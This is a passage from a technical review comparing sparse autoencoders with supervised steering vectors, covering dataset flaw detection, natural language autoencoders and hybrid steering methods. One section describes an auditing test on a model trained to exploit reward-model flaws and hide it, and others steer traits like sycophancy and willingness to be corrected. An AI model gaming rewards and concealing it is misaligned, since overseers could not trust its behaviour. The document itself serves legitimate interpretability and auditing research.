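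Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects that recent evaluations may understate the value of SAEs because they have mostly used well-defined tasks with good labels and little shift between training and test data. This objection applies only partly to the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, which did include corrupted labels and shifted data. But they flipped labels at random, which shortens a difference-of-means vector without changing its direction. None of their four tests deliberately tied the label to another trait, as Marks and colleagues did. The study also measures detection, so it provides little evidence about how well the same latents would steer.

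### Finding flaws in labelled data

Latents helped reveal flaws in two of the 113 datasets. In one, the task was to tell human writing from ChatGPT's. A latent that scored an AUROC of 0.82 responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about style. A difference-of-means vector computed from these examples would reflect the same difference in punctuation.

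The other was CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels looked ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. Where the vote and the labels disagreed, the latent agreed with the vote far more often than logistic regression did. This suggests that the labelling errors followed a pattern, which logistic regression had partly learned. The latent couldn't learn these errors because its direction was not fitted to the labels.

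Simpler methods could expose both flaws. Logistic regression also flagged mislabelled sentences in CoLA. For the human and AI texts, Kantamneni and colleagues interpreted the classifier's supervised direction the way people interpret latents. They ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looked at where it responded most strongly, which was again on punctuation.

Kantamneni and Engels, in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, say that existing tools for browsing latents still made the search considerably easier. They also doubt that the simpler method would reveal a flaw that is only the second or third most useful cue. A single classifier direction blends all the cues, and its strongest responses may reflect only the largest one, whereas a list of latents shows them separately.

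Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a similar experience while building their test for harmful intent. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. All the harmful prompts were instructions. The two sets also differed in formatting, such as ending in brackets. With help from SAEs, the team corrected these differences before running the main comparison, in which a linear probe trained on the corrected data beat the SAEs.

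They aren't sure they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone, though they think the method used by Kantamneni and colleagues might have worked. They also point out that the latents don't have to come from the model under study, because the flaw is in the text. Someone could use the public dictionaries for Gemma 2 to check examples before computing a vector for a larger model that has no SAEs.

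### Are SAEs better for discovery than for control?

*Position* uses this difference to explain why SAEs do badly in some studies and well in others. In the negative results on detection, steering and unlearning, the researchers started with a concept and tried to act on it. In the positive results, they didn't know which concept they were looking for. The concept could still be familiar. For example, a researcher may understand surprise without knowing that it makes people click on headlines.

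The main example is a 2025 method by Rajiv Movva and colleagues for finding which features of a text predict an outcome. They train an SAE on numerical representations of whole texts, select the latents that best predict the outcome, and have a language model describe them. On datasets such as headlines and their engagement levels, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model directly. In a later study, they applied SAEs to the human preferences used to train chatbots and found that people often preferred toxic replies. Anyone who used those preferences as labels for good replies would have unintentionally included toxicity in the concept.

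*Position* also explains why a flawed latent does less harm in discovery than in steering or detection, where its errors affect the result directly. If a latent for surprise misses half of the surprising headlines, it can still suggest that surprise matters. A researcher can then label the headlines for surprise and test the idea without the latent.

This distinction is useful but doesn't fit every case. In the regular-expression study, the researchers knew what the model had to stop writing, and the SAE still beat the supervised methods. The work on flawed datasets suggests that simpler methods can also make some discoveries, though perhaps less easily. *Position* acknowledges some of this and doesn't rule out using SAEs for known concepts.

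### Should an edit use the latent that revealed the concept?

After finding a concept through a latent, a researcher can edit the model with that latent or collect examples of the concept and compute a new vector. AXBENCH comes close to testing this choice, because all of its concepts came from descriptions of latents. The difference of means and ReFT-r1 steered better than the latents, but the probe steered worse, so a new vector isn't always an improvement. Choosing latents by their effect on the output would narrow the gap for some concepts.

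The new vector has another advantage when the original problem was a confound. A researcher who has learned that gender is distorting a profession classifier can collect texts that differ only in gender, then use LEACE to erase it. As the word-deletion result shows, they may not even need to edit the activations. Marks and colleagues didn't include a supervised gender direction among their baselines, so their results don't show whether zeroing latents works better than erasing gender with labels collected after the discovery.

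However, a bad description can ruin the new vector. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Examples written to fit that description would produce a vector for the concept of researchers. A researcher can catch such mistakes before computing the vector by checking whether the latent is active on the new positives and inactive on the new negatives.

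Using the latent makes more sense when good examples are hard to write, or when the edit should happen only where the concept is already present. Zeroing the latent is also the quickest way to test whether the concept matters, because it requires no new data. For a concept that someone can describe and vary independently of others, the evidence favours using the latent to find it and a new vector to control it.

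### Discovery without a dictionary

Discovery no longer depends on SAEs either. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that describes activations in ordinary sentences. One language model turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and another turns the text back into an activation $\text{AR}(z)$. Training them together minimises

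$$\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

The text replaces an SAE's list of latents, so the method isn't limited to a fixed dictionary. Its reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The method helped Anthropic trace a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and in one case before the prompt gave any plausible hint of it. This led the team to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. People probably wouldn't have thought to label activations for "the user is really Russian".

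In another test, an AI agent had to work out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Researchers had trained the model to exploit known flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Agents with the new method could find the cause without seeing the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. The SAEs had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The comparison favoured the new method in one respect, because the method's two language models started as copies of the model under investigation and may already have known about the flaws.

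Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the descriptions often contain false details and advise looking for themes that recur across tokens. Each description also takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a long conversation is impractical.

Researchers can also use a description of a model's activations to edit them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the team changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled. To steer the model's suspicion that it was being tested, the team used a supervised vector, computed from a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched prompt without that statement.

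## Can labels and a dictionary be combined?

Researchers can combine labelled examples with a dictionary. The simplest way is to use the labels to choose a latent, as in the experiments with Stack Exchange tags. Other methods build a new vector from several latents, or use the dictionary to correct or explain a vector computed from labels.

### Amplifying the latents that separate the examples

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, alter the labelled activations before computing a vector from them. Their method, SDCV, has four steps:

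1. Encode the activations of the positive and negative examples with an SAE.
2. Give each latent $j$ a score for how well it separates the two sets. The score is the gap between its average activations, divided by its variances within the sets:
$$s_j = \frac{|\bar z_j^+ - \bar z_j^-|}{\sigma_{j,+}^2 + \sigma_{j,-}^2}$$
3. Multiply the $k$ highest-scoring latents by a factor $m$ in every example, decode the result and add back the reconstruction error.
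4. Compute a difference of means, or train a probe, on the altered activations.

Although Zhao and colleagues call this denoising, it doesn't remove anything. If $v$ is the ordinary difference of means and $S$ the set of amplified latents, the new difference of means is

$$v' = v + (m-1)\sum_{j \in S} (\bar z_j^+ - \bar z_j^-)\,d_j$$

SDCV therefore adds a weighted sum of the dictionary's decoder directions to the original vector, with the weights determined by the labels. The experiments used values of $m$ from 10 to 100, so the added part could easily be larger than the original vector.

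Zhao and colleagues tested six concepts with 50 prompts each. Their success rate is the share of prompts showing the desired behaviour with steering, minus the share without it. The table gives the percentages for the difference of means.

| Concept | Llama-3.1-8B: plain, SDCV | Gemma-2-2B: plain, SDCV |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18, 24 | 0, 2 |
| Willingness to be modified | 28, 30 | 6, 8 |
| Preference for immediate rewards | 12, 18 | 10, 14 |
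| Positive product reviews | 38, 44 | 12, 12 |
| Left-leaning political speech | 20, 36 | 16, 16 |
| Positive tweets | −2, 2 | 10, 8 |

The reported gains range from 4 to 16 points, but the second row shows a gain of only 2 on Llama, and the average gain on Gemma was 1 point. Probes improved more, from an average of 9.7% to 18.7% on Llama, but that only brought them level with the plain difference of means, which averaged 19%.

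Some of the gain may be luck, because each reply is worth two points, the search on Llama covered 35 combinations of $k$ and $m$, and the paper describes no separate tuning prompts. The search on Gemma covered fewer values of $k$ and produced smaller gains, which fits this explanation, but Gemma was also harder to steer. However, amplifying latents outside the chosen set generally lowered success, so the choice of latents does seem to matter.

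*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) builds the whole vector from latents. It uses labelled texts to measure how often each latent is active when the model produces the desired kind of text. It then adds latents one at a time, choosing whichever is predicted to bring the model's latent activity closest to those frequencies. In the main test, a model had to ask a question about a topic, and the vector steered it towards one of seven kinds of question, such as those about causes or alternatives. The method beat a reimplementation of SDCV on most of the seven kinds, but the comparison didn't include an ordinary difference of means.

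### Training a vector inside a few latents

*SAE-SSV* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses labels both to choose latents and to train their weights in the steering vector $v$. It first keeps the 128 latents whose averages differ most between the two classes, relative to the variation within each class. It then trains 50 linear classifiers on random subsets of the examples, averages the classifiers' weights and keeps only the latents with the largest average weights. $v$ can be nonzero only on those latents.

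Training starts from the difference between the classes' average latent activations, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$. If $z' = z + v$ is the edited list for a negative example, the loss is

$$\lVert z' - \mu^+ \rVert^2 - \lVert z' - \mu^- \rVert^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \beta \lVert v \rVert_1$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is a language-modelling loss that penalises poor text. The first two terms expand to $-2\,z' \cdot (\mu^+ - \mu^-)$ plus a constant, so they push $v$ along the difference of means however far it has already moved. Only $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ depends on the model's output.

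On Llama-3.1-8B, the method made sentiment positive in 63.2% of outputs, compared with 45.6% for the best baseline, which used a difference of means. It shifted political views to the right in 60.5% of outputs, compared with 45.2%, and produced false statements in 34.1%, compared with 31.2%. It also had the highest success rate on every task with two Gemma models. On sentiment and politics, its steered text had a slightly more varied vocabulary than unsteered text, while every baseline reduced variety.

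These results don't show that the dictionary helped, because the four baselines took their directions from activations without training them on the model's output. In AXBENCH, ReFT-r1, which has such training but no dictionary, steered more than twice as well as the difference of means. He et al. also tested their own vector without training, and it succeeded on 13.7% of sentiment outputs, compared with 12.3% for no steering. The untrained vector's strength may have been poorly chosen, but most of the method's success evidently came from training. A fair comparison would train an unrestricted vector with the same loss and labels.

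The trained vectors partly carried over to new datasets, but with more side effects. On film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, success rose from 20.2% without steering to 37.8%, while incoherent or irrelevant outputs rose from 16.7% to 28.7%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, such outputs rose from 9.8% to 41.3%.

### Using the dictionary to measure an edit

One latent in Gemma-2-2B is active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but adding its direction makes the model write the digits of years. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, deal with such mismatches by using the SAE to measure the effects of steering. Their method, SAE-TS, works as follows:

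1. Take 50,000 decoder directions from a larger SAE as sample steering vectors, and set each one's strength so that the model's prediction loss rises by 0.5.
2. Generate text with each vector, run the text through the SAE, and record how much each latent's average activation differs from its average on unsteered text.
3. Fit a linear map $\hat y = xM + b$ from a vector $x$ to these changes $y$.
4. To raise latent $j$, steer with
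$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j \rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb \rVert}$$

The column $M_j$ is the direction predicted to raise latent $j$ the most per unit of length. The term $b$ represents changes that tend to occur regardless of which vector is added, and the second part of the formula pushes against them. The method doesn't require labeled examples of the concept, but someone has to choose a target latent.

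Chalnev and colleagues also tried using a pseudoinverse of $M$ to solve for a vector that raises the target and leaves every other latent unchanged, but it worked much worse. They suggest that $M_j$ already accounts for some side effects. A sample vector that disturbs many latents reaches the loss limit at a low strength, so its measured effect on the target is small.

They tested the method on nine topics, with each text starting from the words "I think". GPT-4o-mini graded how well each text met the goal and how coherent it was. The score is the product of the two grades, each scaled to between 0 and 1.

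| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE-TS | 0.360 | 0.338 |
| Difference of means | 0.217 | 0.253 |
| Decoder direction of one latent | 0.129 | 0.218 |
| Pseudoinverse | 0.120 | – |

On the larger model, the difference of means beat SAE-TS on four topics and tied on one. Part of SAE-TS's remaining lead may come from the grader, GPT-4o-mini. Steering with the correction term alone also raised coherence scores, and it filled the text with proper nouns, which GPT-4o-mini may have rated more highly. Subtracting the same term from the difference of means would show how much of the lead depends on it.

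SAE-TS also needs a latent for the concept. The SAE for the 9B model had none specific to London, so the team combined latents for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, a 2025 follow-up, uses the same kind of linear map but sets a target for several latents, chosen by contrasting examples labeled as desired and undesired.

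### Finding a language from text in one language

Steering a model into Portuguese with a difference of means usually requires text in other languages for comparison, often translations of the same sentences. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) replaces that text with random tokens. It runs about 100 Portuguese sentences through the model and lists the latents that are active in every one. Most of these respond to things like punctuation, so it removes any that are also active in every random sequence. Usually fewer than five remain. The steering vector is the sum of their decoder directions, weighted by their average activations on the Portuguese sentences.

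The filter is essential, because without it the score on a translation test fell by a factor of about 19. The model had to translate an English sentence without being told the target language. The score is the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. The averages below cover twelve languages, three datasets and three models.

| Method | Data for the vector | Score |
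|---|---|---|
| Language named in the prompt | None | 30.8 |
| LangFIR | One language | 21.8 |
| Difference of means | Parallel translations | 20.5 |
| Difference of means using SAE latents | Parallel translations | 14.2 |
| No steering | None | 1.6 |

LangFIR only slightly outperformed the difference of means, but it used less demanding data and performed similarly with only ten sentences. A useful baseline would subtract the average activation on random tokens from the average on Portuguese. It would need no more data than LangFIR, though the vector would also contain whatever separates real text from random tokens.

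In a second test, the models read an English passage and had to answer a question in another language. Naming the language in the prompt now did worse than steering, averaging 10.8, because the models mostly kept writing in English. LangFIR averaged 19.4 and the difference of means 18.9, though the difference of means scored higher on one of the three models.

### Why encoding a supervised vector is misleading

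A dictionary might also explain a vector that already works. It is tempting to run the vector through the SAE's encoder and read off the active latents, but Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, show that this can give the wrong latents for two reasons. A small example shows both. Suppose an SAE has three latents that read a two-dimensional activation $(x, y)$:

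$$A = \text{ReLU}(x + 8), \qquad B = \text{ReLU}(y), \qquad C = \text{ReLU}(-y)$$

Every activation has $x = -8$, so the offset of 8 keeps $A$ inactive. A positive example has activation $(-8, 0)$ and a negative example has $(-8, 3)$. Only $B$ differs between them, and it is active on the negative example.

The steering vector is the difference, $(0, -3)$. Encoding it gives $A = 8$, $B = 0$ and $C = 3$. $A$ is active because the subtraction removed the constant $-8$ that its offset normally cancels. $B$ is zero because latents can't be negative, and $C$ is active because it points in the opposite direction to $B$. The encoding therefore includes two latents that neither example activated and omits $B$, the one that matters. Doubling the vector doesn't help, since $A$ stays at 8.

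Mayne and colleagues found both problems in Gemma 2 2B with a vector for willingness to be corrected. Four of the top five latents in the vector's encoding were also in the top five for a vector of zeros, and the strongest had an activation of 95 for the real vector and 89 for the zeros. Of the latents active on positive or negative examples, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones, so the vector should reduce their activations. One of these latents had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with a latent that was rarely active on any example, and the encoding wrongly included the rarely active one.

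### Better ways to take a vector apart

Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the positive and negative activations separately, then subtracting. In the example, this correctly gives $-3$ for $B$ and zero for the others. However, each encoding adds its own reconstruction error, and the result still has to steer as well as the original. Whether it does seems to vary by model. In LangFIR's baselines, the difference of means using SAE latents nearly matched the ordinary one on two Gemma 3 models, but scored 4.7 against 22.2 on Llama-3.1-8B.

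Another approach skips the encoder and looks for a few decoder directions whose weighted sum is close to the vector:

$$\min_c\ \Big\lVert v - \sum_j c_j\, d_j \Big\rVert^2, \qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ nonzero weights } c_j$$

The forum post *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* tests gradient pursuit, an algorithm that approximates a vector as a sum of a few latents. Two latents were enough to rebuild a refusal vector for Phi-3 Mini, and subtracting average encodings found the same two. The three latents found for a sycophancy vector had vague meanings, one of them apparently related to multiple-choice answers, and their sum steered less effectively than the original vector. On Gemma models, no small set of latents reproduced the effect of sycophancy steering.

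Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, avoid the mismatch by training a new SAE with just 16 latents on differences between activations. To get these differences, they pair each positive activation with the most similar negative one in its batch and subtract. They name each latent by steering with it and having a language model describe what changed.

For a contrast between medical questions and general instructions, the latents they kept included ones for cell signalling, treatments and diseases. To measure consistency, they had a model name the main concept that steering added to each reply, then computed how similar those concepts were. The average similarity was 0.14 to 0.21 for the difference of means and 0.33 to 0.46 for the latents. Part of this difference came from discarding latents that had no clear effect. Narrow topics are also more consistent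 than broad ones, so a higher score doesn't mean a latent is a better vector for medicine as a whole.

### Do hybrids beat supervised vectors with the same labels?

The best evidence for combining labels and a dictionary comes from Liu and colleagues, who compared four SAE methods with two baselines, a difference of means and a probe, made from the same examples. On Llama-2-7B, all four SAE methods beat both baselines on toxic language and knowledge conflicts, even before neighbouring latents were added. On sentiment, two of the four scored 60% and 66%, compared with 45% and 48% for the baselines, although their text was somewhat less fluent. On Gemma-2-2B, the advantages were smaller or absent.

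Hybrids can therefore beat simple supervised vectors, but none of these studies compares a hybrid with an unrestricted vector trained on the same labels to change the model's output. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses a difference of means partly because SAE steering "has not shown a clear advantage in comparable settings".

The advantage may also be limited because SDCV, SAE-SSV, SAE-TS and LangFIR each produce one fixed vector, which a supervised method could in principle find without a dictionary. The dictionary can only guide the search, which should help most when labels are scarce or unreliable. LangFIR's results with ten sentences fit this, but Kantamneni and colleagues found no such benefit for detection. Training restricted and unrestricted vectors on 10, 100 and 1,000 examples could test whether steering is different.

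### Precision or a readable account of the edit?

The clearest sign of precision comes from LangFIR, in which Wong and colleagues projected out the top two latents for Portuguese at a given layer. This made the model worse at predicting Portuguese text but hardly affected other languages. English was an exception, since removing its latents had little effect even on English. They don't report the same test for a difference of means, so it isn't clear that the dictionary made the edit more precise. The other hybrids haven't been tested for precision on a benchmark like RAVEL.

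An edit is easier to interpret when it uses few latents and the list of latents describes all of it. A person can inspect the handful that LangFIR uses, but SDCV's search allowed up to 50,000 amplified latents, and its vector also keeps the original difference of means, which is not in the list. Even a short list can be hard to interpret. Morise examined the ten most influential latents in a vector for making replies harmless. Four were obviously related to safety or refusal, while the other six responded to phrases such as "It's important" or "Thank you for sharing".

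An imperfect list can still expose a problem with the labels. The latent with the largest weight in He and colleagues' sentiment vector is described as "Negative sentiments towards characters in movies", and their training examples were all film reviews. To steer sentiment in other kinds of text, someone could drop that latent, or add examples from other subjects and recompute the vector.
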